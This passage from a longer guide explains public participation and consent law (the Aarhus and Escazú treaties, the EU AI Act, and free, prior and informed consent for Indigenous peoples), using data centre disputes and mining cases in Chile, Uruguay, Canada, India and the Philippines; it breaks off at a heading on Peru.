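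Officials can close off options long before a hearing. In the Netherlands, the government agreed in 2006 that a nuclear power station would run until 2033. When the public could later comment on its licence, the authorities could refuse it only on grounds of nuclear safety, so the committee found that not all options were open. A council would have the same problem if it promised a data centre company a site before consulting anyone and could no longer back out. But a looser promise can be lawful. A Dutch municipality agreed "in principle" to cooperate with a wind farm developer, and the committee found no proof that this stopped the province from leaving the site out of its plan.

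Publicity can also mislead people about what is still undecided. Lithuanian officials' notice and brochures described a planned power line as overhead, although the officials could still have chosen to bury it. The committee found a breach because residents could not tell that this option was open.

The time people need depends on how much they have to read. The committee accepted 60 working days for more than 6,000 pages about a Portuguese project but called ten working days for 1,776 files manifestly unreasonable. Under Portuguese law, revised documents were approved automatically if officials gave the public more than ten working days to comment on them. The committee found that this rule also broke the convention.

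Hearings, like deadlines, can make participation impractical. One in the Czech Republic ran for 17 hours, until three in the morning. The committee said people could not participate effectively after waiting for more than a full working day, and it doubted that the officials were fit to listen.

Anyone may comment, not only people living nearby, and officials may not require comments to be "reasoned", as Kazakhstan did. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2004-2014)* describes a Romanian case in which officials invited selected organisations into a working group on energy strategy. The committee held that a closed advisory group does not count as public participation, whoever sits on it. AI companies and agencies that consult only a hand-picked panel of stakeholders would not meet this standard either.

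The authority must take due account of all comments in its published reasons. As Schneider and Andrusevych report from a Polish case, it can group similar comments, but it must explain what it accepted, how the decision reflects this, and why it rejected the rest. A Lithuanian decision was inadequate because it gave only the dates of the hearings and a reference to the minutes. The developer's consultant cannot write the replies for the authority. If villagers report that three wells ran dry in the last drought, the permit has to address those wells. A permit stating only that officials considered all submissions would be open to challenge.

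### The threat of annulment

Both treaties require governments to let people challenge a decision's procedure and substance before a court or a similar independent body. Under Aarhus, the remedies must be effective, include injunctions where appropriate, and not be prohibitively expensive. Where appropriate, Escazú also requires governments to help claimants prove environmental damage, for example by shifting the burden of proof to the other side.

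A court's power to annul a permit can make a consultation binding on an authority that remains free to disagree with the public. If the permit is annulled, the company may lose months of work and its lenders may withdraw, so it has a reason to make sure officials answer objections properly. The threat is weaker than a veto, though, because the authority can usually repeat the procedure, write better reasons and reach the same result. In *Gemeinde Altrip* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice also allowed national courts to disregard a procedural defect if the decision would have been the same without it, provided claimants do not have to prove that the defect changed the outcome.

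Annulment can also come too late. Slovakia first permitted two reactors at its Mochovce nuclear power station in 1986, and in 2008 its nuclear regulator approved changes to them without consulting the public. The Aarhus committee found a breach. It warned that once an installation has been built, political and commercial pressures effectively rule out discussion of its construction and technology. In 2013 Slovakia's Supreme Court annulled the approval because the regulator had shut out the environmental group Greenpeace. But the regulator let construction continue while it reconsidered, and the first of the two reactors began supplying electricity in 2023. To stop the project, Greenpeace would have needed an order halting the work before the case ended.

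### The compliance committees

People who can't resolve a complaint in their own country can take it to a treaty's compliance committee. Members of the Aarhus committee serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They hear complaints from any member of the public, from one government about another, from a government about its own failings, and from the treaty's secretariat. In one case, a Scottish community council qualified as a member of the public because its volunteers had no regulatory powers.

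The committee can investigate, decide whether a country has broken the convention and recommend changes, but it cannot cancel a permit, fine a government or award compensation. According to a Council of the European Union paper, the committee's findings become an official interpretation that binds the parties if the Meeting of the Parties, where all member governments decide together, endorses them. The parties can then ask the country for a timetable, issue a caution or, as a last resort, suspend its rights and privileges under the treaty.

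The newer Escazú committee can also only recommend changes, because Article 18 of the agreement describes it as non-judicial and non-punitive. Once it accepts a complaint, the government has four months to reply and other members of the public have two months to comment, according to *Communications overview*, a guide from ECLAC, the UN regional commission that serves as the treaty's secretariat. The committee then considers the merits.

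Neither route is fast enough for someone who has to stop construction next month. In March 2025 the Aarhus committee was still resolving cases from 2015 to 2017, according to Bechtel's *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (2025). Its volunteer members had two staff to support them. By July 2026 they were about to be left with part of one person's time, according to a letter from EEB (2026), a federation of environmental groups. Thirty-five per cent of complaints from the public had been ruled inadmissible or closed without findings, according to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* (2026).

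The parties have done little about this. At their November 2025 meeting in Geneva, they kept contributions voluntary, as the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records, although only about $20,000 was available for 2026. In June 2026, most parties still had not paid what they owed, according to EEB's *Aarhus Convention* (2026).

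The Escazú parties met in Nassau, the Bahamas, in April 2026. They set up working groups on pollution registers and access to justice, according to ECLAC's *COP 4 of the Escazú Agreement Approves Key Decisions* (2026), and approved guidelines for national plans to implement the treaty. They also extended the compliance committee's mandate by a year. They will next meet in April 2028.

### Laws that changed and a government that refused

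Complaints have nonetheless changed laws. ClientEarth's *Compliance Committee of the Aarhus Convention rules EU in breach* (2017) reported the committee's finding that year that the EU was preventing individuals and environmental groups from bringing cases in its courts. In 2021 the EU amended its rules so that environmental groups could ask its institutions to review many more of their own decisions. Members of the public can also ask if they show that the alleged breach of environmental law impairs their rights and affects them directly, unlike the public at large. Otherwise, they must show a sufficient public interest and have the support of at least 4,000 people from five or more EU countries. The reform left out decisions approving state subsidies, which the committee found also broke the convention. The parties took up that finding in November 2025.

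Czech law changed as well. The committee had found that the authorities did not have to take due account of public comments when they issued the final permit, and that environmental groups lost their right to participate after the environmental assessment. A 2015 law then required each assessment statement to explain how officials had dealt with the comments, and the committee accepted that this met the duty at that stage. Bechtel also credits the committee with reforms in Germany and with limits on what claimants pay in British environmental cases. Bechtel works for ClientEarth, a legal group that uses the complaints procedure, but the laws were enacted. In all these cases, the complaint changed the rules for later projects but may not have helped the people who brought it.

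The UK is an example of a government declining to cooperate. In 2017 the campaign group Friends of the Earth complained to the committee about the lack of public consultation on the bill that set out how EU law, including environmental law, would continue after Brexit. The committee ruled against the UK eight years later. According to Friends of the Earth's *Briefing*, the UK still has no consistent system for consulting the public on draft laws that may significantly affect the environment.

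At the Geneva meeting, the UK refused to endorse this finding and another on the cost of going to court. Day reports that it also wanted to postpone endorsing the findings against every country until the next regular meeting, four years later. The parties decide by consensus, which gives a government under criticism considerable leverage over its own case. They agreed to postpone only the decision on the UK. In April 2026 the committee asked the UK for a plan to comply. According to Landmark Chambers, the government replied that a plan would not be appropriate because the parties had never endorsed the draft decision.

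### Google's data centre in Cerrillos

Google's plan to invest about $200 million in a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, drew opposition because of its demand for water. The centre would cool its computers with groundwater. According to Google's environmental filing, which residents read during the permit process, it would use up to 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day, in a region that had been in drought for about a decade.

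Residents formed a campaign group, MOSACAT, and objected. In a municipal consultation, more voters opposed the data centre than supported it. The vote had no legal force, unlike some ballots that American towns now hold on data centres. The environmental authority approved the project in 2020. The campaign continued, and Google proposed to cool the computers with air instead.

In February 2024 Santiago's environmental tribunal partly annulled the permit. It held that the authority had not properly assessed how climate change would affect the aquifer, and ordered a reassessment. In September 2024 Google announced that it would not proceed with the original project and would start a new permit process for one that uses air cooling.

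The vote alone did not stop the authority from granting the permit. Disclosure and the campaign probably influenced Google, since it offered to change the cooling system while its permit was still valid, but the drought and the company's own water targets also gave it reasons to do so. The tribunal's ruling had a clearer effect, because Google could no longer rely on its permit for the water-cooled design without a new assessment. The tribunal based its decision on the missing climate analysis, not on how residents had voted.

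The outcome of the case can't be credited to the Escazú Agreement either. Chile joined only in 2022, two years after the permit, and the tribunal applied Chilean environmental law. The treaty requires governments to allow such court challenges, but Chile already did.

### Water figures in Uruguay

Google bought land in Canelones, Uruguay, near Montevideo, for another water-cooled data centre. Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, asked the environment ministry how much water the centre would use. The ministry treated the answer as confidential, so Pena went to court to obtain the figure and won.

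The figures showed that the centre would need 7.6 million litres of water a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. They attracted wide attention in 2023, when a severe drought left Montevideo with salty tap water. Google then replaced the design with a smaller, air-cooled one. In 2024 it announced that it would go ahead and invest more than $850 million.

The court ordered only the release of information and did not rule on the data centre itself. Any effect on the design came from how people used the numbers and from the drought, which made the original plan look reckless. But residents needed the numbers to argue about whether the plan was tolerable. Environmental groups elsewhere could try the same approach. IHRB criticises the EU rules that keep the energy and water data of individual data centres secret. Those rules are hard to reconcile with a treaty that requires officials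 to interpret commercial secrecy narrowly.

In both countries, participation seems to have changed the cooling system rather than kept the data centre out. That may give people worried about water most of what they wanted. But an air-cooled centre can use more electricity, so people worried about power stations or the grid may be worse off.

### What carries over to AI

The treaties can cover data centres because the buildings affect their surroundings. Aarhus covers them if national law requires an environmental assessment with public participation, if they include a large enough power plant, or if the government decides they may have a significant effect on the environment. It does not list them among the activities that always require participation. Escazú covers projects and permits that may have a significant environmental impact. Developers therefore have a reason to argue that their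 data centre is too small for an assessment, or to split it into several applications.

Most software falls outside both treaties. A welfare office does not need an environmental permit to score claimants for fraud, nor do police need one to put facial recognition cameras in a station. The people affected have to rely on AI law, which gives them much weaker rights.

The EU AI Act mostly requires organisations to inform people. Under Article 26, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. Organisations that use the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people, although separate rules govern how much police have to disclose. The welfare office would have to tell claimants about the scoring system, but not to ask them whether to use it.

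Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm the system might do, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify a regulator. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but the article does not require organisations to consult anyone affected.

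Because of the postponement, these duties start in December 2027 for the Annex III areas, and the duty to inform workers about high-risk AI in regulated products starts in August 2028. Before those dates, an organisation that skips these steps does not break the Act, though data protection or employment law may impose similar duties.

Article 19 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI get public discussion and consultation "as appropriate". This covers broad policy questions, so a government could comply by holding a national debate on facial recognition and still let the police install cameras at Victoria without asking anyone there. Article 16 comes closer to covering individual systems, since it requires risk assessments to consider the views of people whose rights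 may be at stake, but again only where appropriate. The convention has no committee to which the public can complain.

| If a welfare office plans to score claimants | Environmental treaties, if they applied | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it tell claimants? | Yes, while it can still drop the plan | Yes, but not before it decides | Depends on national law |
| Must it hear them? | Yes | No | Where appropriate |
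| Must it answer their objections? | Yes, in published reasons | No | No |
| Can they challenge a failure to consult them? | Yes, in court | No, because there is no such duty | Only if national law creates the duty |

A city or national government could apply the treaties' procedure for environmental decisions to high-risk software. Before signing a contract, a welfare office, for example, would publish the system's purpose, error rates and test results for different groups of claimants. It would invite comments on whether to use the system at all, allow perhaps six weeks for them, and publish its responses. The law would have to let claimants seek annulment of the decision, because otherwise the office could ignore them without consequence.

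Parts of the procedure would work better for software than for buildings. A court can order an office to switch off a scoring system, but a finished reactor is much harder to undo. A trial can also keep options open if the office has not signed a long contract. Similarly, the police could run a six-month camera pilot during a consultation, but only if they were prepared to remove the cameras afterwards.

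Other parts would need adapting, because AI systems keep changing after launch. Under Article 6(10) of the Aarhus Convention, authorities must consult again, where appropriate, when they reconsider or update an activity's operating conditions. A law on AI would have to specify which changes require a new consultation, such as a new purpose, a new group of people or a marked rise in errors. Otherwise the office could consult on a modest system and replace it with a much more intrusive one after the comment period closed.

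## Running a consent process with Indigenous peoples

The environmental treaties guarantee the public a hearing, whereas free, prior and informed consent requires negotiation aimed at agreement. If the aquifer in the data centre example lay under the territory of an Indigenous people, the company and the government would have to bring the plan to that people before anyone approved it, and accept that they might refuse.

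The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, described what a consent process involves in its 2018 study. The study is guidance, not law, and national courts often require less.

### What each word requires

| Word | What to check | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Could the people refuse without losing anything they already had? | Threats, arrests, or public services that depend on the answer |
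| Prior | Did talks begin before the government or company committed itself? | A licence, site or contract that nobody will reopen |
| Informed | Did the people understand the worst case, and could they test it with their own experts? | A summary from the developer, in the wrong language |
| Consent | Did the people's own institution explicitly agree, under its own rules? | An attendance list, or the signature of someone the company picked |

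Consent is free if nobody obtains it through intimidation, manipulation or harassment. The process must not restrict the people's access to services and rights they already have. If a government will build a village's clinic only if the people accept the data centre, their agreement is not free, because the government owes its citizens health care whether or not they agree. Consent can still be free if the people are offered a share of the centre's revenue, because they would lose nothing they already had by refusing.

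People can also feel pressure to agree because they believe a project is inevitable. First Nations in Canada signed formal agreements on 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, but according to the Expert Mechanism, they sometimes signed for projects they did not want but believed they could not object to. A signed agreement is therefore weak evidence of consent on its own. Anyone judging a past process should find out what the people thought would happen if they refused.

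"Prior" means before any decision that allows the project to proceed, and preferably while the developer is still designing it. This goes further than the Aarhus rule that options must be open when the public takes part, because it also applies to the company's own commitments. A company that seeks consent after ordering its cooling equipment is too late, even if the government has not yet issued a permit. The people also need time to study the plan and decide in their own way, which may not fit a statutory comment period.

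For their consent to be informed, the people need to know the project's size, pace, purpose and reversibility, the areas it will affect, all the harm it could do, and the compensation offered. For the data centre, this includes how much water it would pump in a drought, whether the aquifer could recover, and whether the company plans to expand. The information must be accurate and in a language the people understand, and officials may have to present it orally.

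Consent should nearly always be in writing. The company cannot get it by signing up individual landowners, because the decision belongs to the people collectively, and they choose which institution speaks for them. Taking part in talks is not consent. In a Norwegian case about compulsory cuts to reindeer herds, the Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its ruling, although the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that rulings like this will discourage Indigenous peoples from participating, because their participation may be used against them.

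A legitimate institution can still leave some people out. The study notes that men dominate some Indigenous governments, and encourages these institutions to include women, young people and people with disabilities. A developer can ask how the institution heard from these groups, but should not set up a rival body that is more likely to agree, because it would then be using inclusion to choose who negotiates for the other side.

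### From first contact to an answer

The process should not begin at all with peoples who live in voluntary isolation. Their decision to avoid contact can itself count as a refusal. With other peoples, the guidance implies roughly this sequence.

1. **Find out who decides.** The developer asks which institution represents the people and whether they have a consent protocol, which is a set of their own rules for outsiders who want their agreement. Peoples in at least ten countries, including Belize, Brazil and Canada, have been writing such protocols. The developer's own guidelines should not override them.
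2. **Agree on the process.** The two sides settle the timetable, languages and meeting places. The people also make clear how they will reach a decision, including how much support counts as consent.
3. **Arrange independent advice.** The people choose their own lawyers and technical experts before they have to respond to the plan.
4. **Study the effects.** The people take part in the environmental, social and cultural assessments, which should be finished before there is a firm proposal.
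5. **Negotiate.** The people can propose something else, such as air cooling, a smaller building or a different site. A meeting at which officials only explain the plan does not count.
6. **Leave the people to decide.** They follow their own procedure, and the developer does not lobby individual members while they do so.
7. **Record the answer.** The record covers how the talks went as well as the result, including any conditions and disagreements.

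If the people agree, the contract should describe the project, how long it will last and its likely effects. It should also cover compensation, the people's share of the benefits, joint monitoring, and where the parties will take disputes. Vague consent is of little use to either side, because if the contract mentions only "a data centre", the company may think it can double the building's size while the people think they agreed to one hall.

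If an Indigenous community refuses consent, the reason affects what the developer can do next. People who have not received figures on water use may reconsider once they have them, and people who object to water cooling may accept air cooling. But if they don't want a data centre on their land, they have given their answer, and asking again every few months puts pressure on them to change it. The UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme, advises its member companies not to proceed after a refusal.

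Governments can go through all these steps without negotiating seriously. The Expert Mechanism reports complaints of "manufactured" consent, consultation fatigue, and consultation laws that governments wrote without consulting Indigenous peoples. It also warns against replacing these talks with the public hearings that environmental law requires, where the people whose territory is at stake get the same few minutes as everyone else.

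### Who pays for advice

Independent advice costs money, and the developer usually has far more money than the Indigenous people whose consent is sought. The Expert Mechanism says governments have a duty to address this imbalance. It recommends that they set up funds for independent technical help, employ neutral facilitators, and support Indigenous institutions without compromising their independence. It does not settle whether governments should recover the cost from the developer.

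A levy on the developer to fund the people's advisers seems fair, since the people didn't ask for the project, but advisers may try to please whoever pays them. A government could reduce that risk by collecting the money when the company first proposes the project and putting it in an account that the people control. The advisers would report only to the people and receive the same fee whether the answer was yes or no. If a hydrologist, a lawyer and translators cost £100,000, that is 1 per cent of the data centre's £10 million value. Skipping this step may cost more, since some sources the study cites put the cost of a work stoppage in mining and similar industries at more than $1 million a day.

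### Whether consent can be withdrawn

The Global Compact's guide for businesses accepts that Indigenous peoples may revoke their consent "in some circumstances", but doesn't give a general list of those circumstances. Indigenous peoples must be able to consent to each phase of a project separately, in addition to the regular reviews that the Expert Mechanism asks for.

Companies understandably object to this, since few would spend millions on a building that the neighbours could close at any moment. Seeking consent in phases partly answers this objection, because the people can refuse most easily before the company has spent much. They might first allow test wells, then construction once they have seen the results, and later decide on any expansion. The contract can list what would reopen the question between phases, such as false information, pumping above the agreed limit, or unexpected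 damage to the aquifer, and it should specify what happens then. A right to withdraw consent from a finished data centre means little unless someone has set aside the money to shut it down and remove it.

### The legal texts

| Text | When it applies | What the government must do | If the people refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 169, Article 6 | Laws and official measures that may directly affect them | Consult in good faith, aiming at agreement or consent | The government may still act |
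| ILO Convention 169, Article 16 | Relocation | Obtain free and informed consent | Relocation may follow a formal legal procedure |
| UNDRIP, Article 10 | Relocation | Obtain consent and agree on compensation | No relocation |
| UNDRIP, Article 19 | Laws and official measures that may affect them | Consult and cooperate in order to obtain consent | Disputed |
| UNDRIP, Article 29(2) | Hazardous materials on their land | Ensure that nobody stores or disposes of them there without consent | No storage or disposal |
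| UNDRIP, Article 32(2) | Projects affecting their land or resources | Consult and cooperate in order to obtain consent before approval | Disputed |
| *Saramaka* judgment | Large projects with a major impact on their territory | Obtain consent according to the people's customs | The government may not approve the project |

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted Convention 169 in 1989. The treaty binds the countries that have ratified it, many of them in Latin America. The ILO's supervisory experts hold that the duty to consult in Article 6 does not give Indigenous peoples a veto. Article 16 allows relocation only as an exceptional measure and generally requires consent. That requirement is fairly easy to override, because a government that cannot get consent may still move people after a procedure set out in national law, such as a public inquiry, provided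 they have effective representation in it.

UNDRIP followed in 2007 and has no such exception for relocation. But it is a declaration, not a treaty, so its force in a national court depends on that country's law. Article 46 also allows governments to limit the declaration's rights, but only under strict conditions.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against many Latin American and Caribbean states, decided *Saramaka People v. Suriname* in November 2007. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in Suriname's forests. Although they are not indigenous to the region, the court held that they are a tribal people with the same protection for their communal land as Indigenous peoples. Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions in their territory without properly involving them.

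The court accepted that a government may sometimes grant such concessions but set three conditions to ensure the people's survival. The people must participate effectively, they must receive a reasonable benefit, and independent experts must assess the environmental and social effects beforehand. For large projects with a major impact, the government must also obtain free, prior and informed consent. The court based these requirements on the right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty, so the judgment has a firmer legal footing than UNDRIP alone would give it.

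The judgment doesn't specify how large a project must be, or how serious its impact, before consent is required. It might require only good-faith consultation for a small data centre that recycled its cooling water, but one that could dry up the people's only wells would be a strong case for requiring consent. Many projects will fall in between, and developers will tend to describe their own as small.

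National courts have set similar thresholds. Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent if a project would displace a people, store toxic waste on their land or threaten their existence. Lenders can also require consent. Since 2013, the Equator Principles, a set of rules on project risk, have called for consent to projects with adverse impacts on Indigenous peoples. 80 financial institutions had adopted them by the time of the Expert Mechanism's study. A data centre developer may therefore need consent to get a loan even where the courts would not require it.

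The consent standard of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, covers the commercial use of a people's cultural heritage, including their knowledge. As worded, it could apply to a company that wants to train a speech model on a people's recorded stories, even if the computers are far from their land.

### Whether a refusal is a veto

When the UN General Assembly adopted UNDRIP, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, partly because they feared that requiring consent would give Indigenous peoples a veto. All four later endorsed the declaration, but the argument over this continued.

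Much of the debate over whether Indigenous peoples have a veto concerns the phrase "in order to obtain" in Articles 19 and 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. On one reading, consent is only the aim of the talks, and if they fail, a government that has negotiated in good faith may decide for itself. The text supports this reading, because the drafters used much stricter wording for relocation and hazardous materials but did not write that no mine may open without consent.

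On the other reading, a duty to seek consent before approving a project is pointless if a government can approve it after a refusal. People who know that the project will go ahead can bargain only over details, so their agreement is hardly free. This is a strong argument about what makes bargaining fair, but it does not show that every project needs consent. A government could negotiate seriously over a minor access road and still reasonably build it if the talks failed.

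In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN Special Rapporteur, argued that Article 19 does not create a general veto, but that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent. In some contexts, that presumption can become a prohibition. The Expert Mechanism's sliding scale goes somewhat further by requiring consent whenever such an impact is likely, unless the government can justify an override.

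This graduated view fits the texts best. It applies the strict wording on relocation and hazardous materials literally, is consistent with *Saramaka* on large projects, and allows ordinary consultation on small ones. FPIC at its strongest therefore falls short of a veto, because it requires consent but allows a narrow override.

### Kebaowek and the nuclear waste site

Canadian courts have had to decide how much of this applies in domestic law. Kebaowek First Nation's case concerns Chalk River, a nuclear research site on its traditional territory since the 1940s. The First Nation has been unable to use the site for more than 75 years. The operator, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, wanted to build a disposal facility there, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved it in January 2024. The commission concluded that it had no power to decide how UNDRIP should apply in Canadian law.

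In 2025 the Federal Court held that the commission had erred by not using UNDRIP to interpret the government's duty to consult, since Canada had passed an act in 2021 to implement the declaration. The court required a "robust process", which Fasken explains as deep consultation, negotiation towards an agreement both sides can accept, and adaptation to the First Nation's own laws and knowledge. It ordered more talks on this basis, to finish by 30 September 2026, according to the local newspaper The Equity.

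Article 29(2) of UNDRIP forbids disposal of hazardous waste without consent, which is hard to reconcile with the view that FPIC is only a process. The court may still have been right that Kebaowek has no veto in Canada, even if its reading gives little weight to the article's wording. Most of the waste was already at Chalk River, so a refusal would not have removed it, and the court was interpreting Canadian law, in which UNDRIP has only the force that Parliament gives it.

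The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this ruling on 16 October 2026. It held that the 2021 act provides a framework for implementing UNDRIP but does not immediately put its articles into effect. If Canadian law conflicts with the declaration, Parliament must resolve the conflict in consultation with Indigenous peoples. Mach points out that the appeal ruling seems to depart from a 2024 Supreme Court of Canada decision, which found that the act had incorporated UNDRIP into Canadian law. Lara Koerner-Yeo, one of Kebaowek's lawyers, notes that the commission can still consider UNDRIP but no longer has to.

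The October ruling stands unless the Supreme Court agrees to hear Kebaowek's case and decides otherwise. For now, the First Nation has lost even the right it won in 2025 to a robust process, and can rely only on the older duty to consult.

A separate case about the same site had the opposite outcome. In May 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by Canadian Nuclear Laboratories over species at risk and sent the minister's decision back because the reasons given for it were inadequate, as Persaud explains in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*. The ruling may delay the facility but does not affect the dispute over consent.

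### Gitxaała and the online mining claims

In British Columbia, prospectors known as "free miners" could register a mineral claim through an automated website without anyone consulting the First Nations whose land it covered. The fee was $25, according to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear case that tests UNDRIP legislation*. The Gitxaała Nation and Ehattesaht First Nation challenged the system. In 2023 a judge found that it breached the constitutional duty to consult, but refused to enforce the province's 2019 act on UNDRIP.

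On 5 December 2025 the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled two to one that this was too narrow. JFK Law's *BC Court of Appeal Confirms Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* sets out the reasoning. The majority held that the act brought UNDRIP into provincial law with immediate effect, that the government must align its laws with the declaration, and that courts can decide whether a law is consistent with it. They found the claims system "manifestly inconsistent" with the declaration. Justice Riley, who dissented in part, agreed that UNDRIP was part of provincial law but thought courts would exceed their proper role by judging whether other laws were consistent with it.

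The ruling was a major victory for the two nations, but it did not settle whether they could refuse a claim. According to Blakes' *B.C. Court of Appeal Rules Previous "Free Entry" Mineral Tenure Regime Inconsistent* (2025), the majority did not analyse whether Article 32(2) requires anything beyond the constitutional duty to consult. It did not need to, because a website that registered claims without any consultation failed either test. The decision did not immediately affect existing mineral rights, and it left in place a consultation system the province had introduced after the 2023 ruling.

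The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in May 2026 to hear the province's appeal, with a hearing expected in spring 2027 (CFJC Today, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal in British Columbia mineral claims*, 2026). The court's docket lists Kebaowek and several provincial governments among the many participants. On 2 December, the province's new government asked the court to wait because it plans to repeal the 2019 act and expects this to make the appeal pointless (Fraser Valley News Network, *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off*, 2026).

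Anyone planning a project on Indigenous territory in Canada works under rules that may change before construction ends. The constitutional duty to consult will remain, since a province cannot repeal it. Beyond that, a developer's best protection is a detailed agreement with the First Nation. A developer that does only what the courts required in October 2026 may have to start again if the Supreme Court later requires more.

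### Groups with no institutions of their own

Most people whom AI systems affect have no council, customary law or protocol through which to give consent. The 20,000 people who receive payments from a welfare office, for example, may have nothing else in common. If the office wanted their agreement to a fraud-scoring system, it could still use much of the consent procedure for Indigenous peoples, although the recipients do not have the same right to self-determination.

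The steps about timing and information carry over most easily. The office would disclose error rates before signing a contract, as it would in a consultation modelled on the environmental treaties. It can also pay for an expert whom the claimants choose, and let the claimants propose alternatives, such as using the scores only to find people who are receiving too little. It can ask for consent in phases, first for a test on old records, then for a trial in which no payment stops automatically, and only then for full use.

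Finding someone who can say yes or no for the group is harder. The Expert Mechanism addresses a similar problem among Indigenous peoples whom colonial governments dispersed or moved to cities. It recommends that governments help them rebuild their capacity to represent themselves, and that everyone check whether organisations claiming to represent them have a mandate. For claimants, this suggests an elected committee with its own budget. A charity that advises claimants could help organise the election, but it should not consent on their behalf just because the office already knows the charity's staff.

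The committee should settle the decision rule before anyone votes. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 claimants return a ballot, and 2,600 of those voters accept the system. The office could announce that 52 per cent of voters agreed, and opponents could reply that only 13 per cent of claimants did. Both figures are correct, so if the rule is still unsettled after the vote, each side will prefer the figure that suits it.

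Claimants depend on the office for their income, so protecting them from pressure needs special care. Some will suspect that voting "no" could get them investigated. An independent body should therefore run a secret ballot, and the office should never learn who took part.

These steps require a group with a known membership, and the passengers at Victoria are not one. The police could consult them and pay for independent advice to a passengers' panel, but nobody on the panel could consent for the other passengers. A deployer that claims to have the consent of a group without a known membership has probably asked a few people and assumed the others agree.

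## What Indigenous consent has stopped and what it has not

Indigenous peoples have tested consent and consultation laws mostly against mines, oilfields and dams, because few data centres have reached their land yet. These older cases show what governments and companies do when a people refuses a project. What the decision-maker stood to gain also matters, because a minister who already dislikes a mine is easily persuaded to reject it.

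### A refusal that held in India

Vedanta, a mining company then based in London, wanted to dig bauxite, the ore of aluminium, from the Niyamgiri hills in the Indian state of Odisha. About 8,000 Dongria Kondh live there and regard the hills as the home of their god, Niyam Raja. The state government supported the mine and had a stake in it through its own company, the Odisha Mining Corporation.

India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 recognises forest peoples' claims to land they have long used, and gives village assemblies a role in protecting their forests and culture. In 2009 the national environment ministry told states to get the assemblies' consent before giving forest land to developers. The ministry blocked the Niyamgiri mine in 2010, and the Odisha Mining Corporation took it to court.

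In April 2013 India's Supreme Court asked the village assemblies to consider the people's claims, including religious ones, with a judge observing. The ministry would then make the final decision on the mine. Campaigners wanted more than 100 villages to take part, but the state chose only 12. All 12 voted against the mine that July and August, and the ministry rejected it in January 2014.

The ministry had already refused the mine in 2010, before anyone voted, so the votes were not the only reason it was stopped. But a court or a later minister could have reversed that refusal. A few months after the final rejection, India elected a government that was keener on mining, but the hills stayed closed. In 2016 the Supreme Court turned down the Odisha Mining Corporation's request for fresh votes. The votes probably mattered most in these later years, when the villagers could no longer count on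 a sympathetic minister.

The refusal protected these hills but did not end bauxite mining in the region. Vedanta had built a refinery at the foot of Niyamgiri before it had permission to mine there, and it kept the refinery running with bauxite from elsewhere. In 2023 it won the rights to Sijimali, another bauxite deposit in Odisha. Villagers there say officials recorded their assemblies as having consented at meetings that never took place.

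### Engineered consent in the Philippines

The villagers at Sijimali allege engineered consent, meaning agreement that a government or company produces by controlling who answers, how often they are asked, or what is written in the record. The Philippines has long experienced it, even though its law is stricter than India's.

Under the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997, government agencies may not license a project on a people's ancestral land until a national commission certifies that the people has consented. The law defines consent as the consensus of all members, reached under their own customs and free from outside manipulation. A company that cannot persuade the people's leaders therefore has a strong reason to look for other leaders who will agree.

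Opponents say this happened at Mount Canatuan, a mountain on the island of Mindanao that is sacred to the Subanon people. The mining company TVI wanted the mountain's gold. The commission recognised a new council of elders, which approved the mine, but a traditional Subanon court held that the council had no right to speak for the people. TVI mined the mountain anyway. In 2011 it took part in a cleansing ritual and acknowledged that it had wronged the Subanon, but by then it had dug up much of the site.

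The commission should have prevented this, but it is not well placed to do so. The president appoints its members, and several presidents have promoted mining. Companies also pay for the meetings at which communities consider their projects. If the commission wants to hold more meetings, or to investigate who the real leaders are, it has to bill the company that is waiting for its answer.

Officials can also engineer consent through where they draw the boundary of the affected area. If a mine would pollute five villages, they can add ten that would get jobs but no pollution, and the majority will probably favour the mine. Or they can ask only a few of the villages with a claim, as Odisha did. This did not help the mine because opposition was unanimous, but it might have worked if the villagers had been more divided.

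A company can also keep asking. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning any one vote, because turnout varies and some people are undecided. If it can hold four votes and needs to win only one, its chance of getting consent rises to about 76 per cent. A fair rule would let a company ask again only if it has changed the project substantially, and would give the villagers the same right to reconsider a "yes" before construction begins.

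Anyone judging a signed agreement should therefore look for earlier refusals missing from the final record, and ask the people's own institutions whether they recognise the signatories. The number of certificates the commission has issued is weak evidence of genuine consent, because a certificate for engineered consent looks the same as any other.

The Philippine law still constrains companies to some extent. They usually have to negotiate with someone, and mining rules entitle Indigenous communities to a royalty of at least 1 per cent of the value of what a mine produces on their land. But the royalty does not give communities the power to stop a mine, and if the wrong people signed the agreement, the money may go to them.

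### Consultation in Peru

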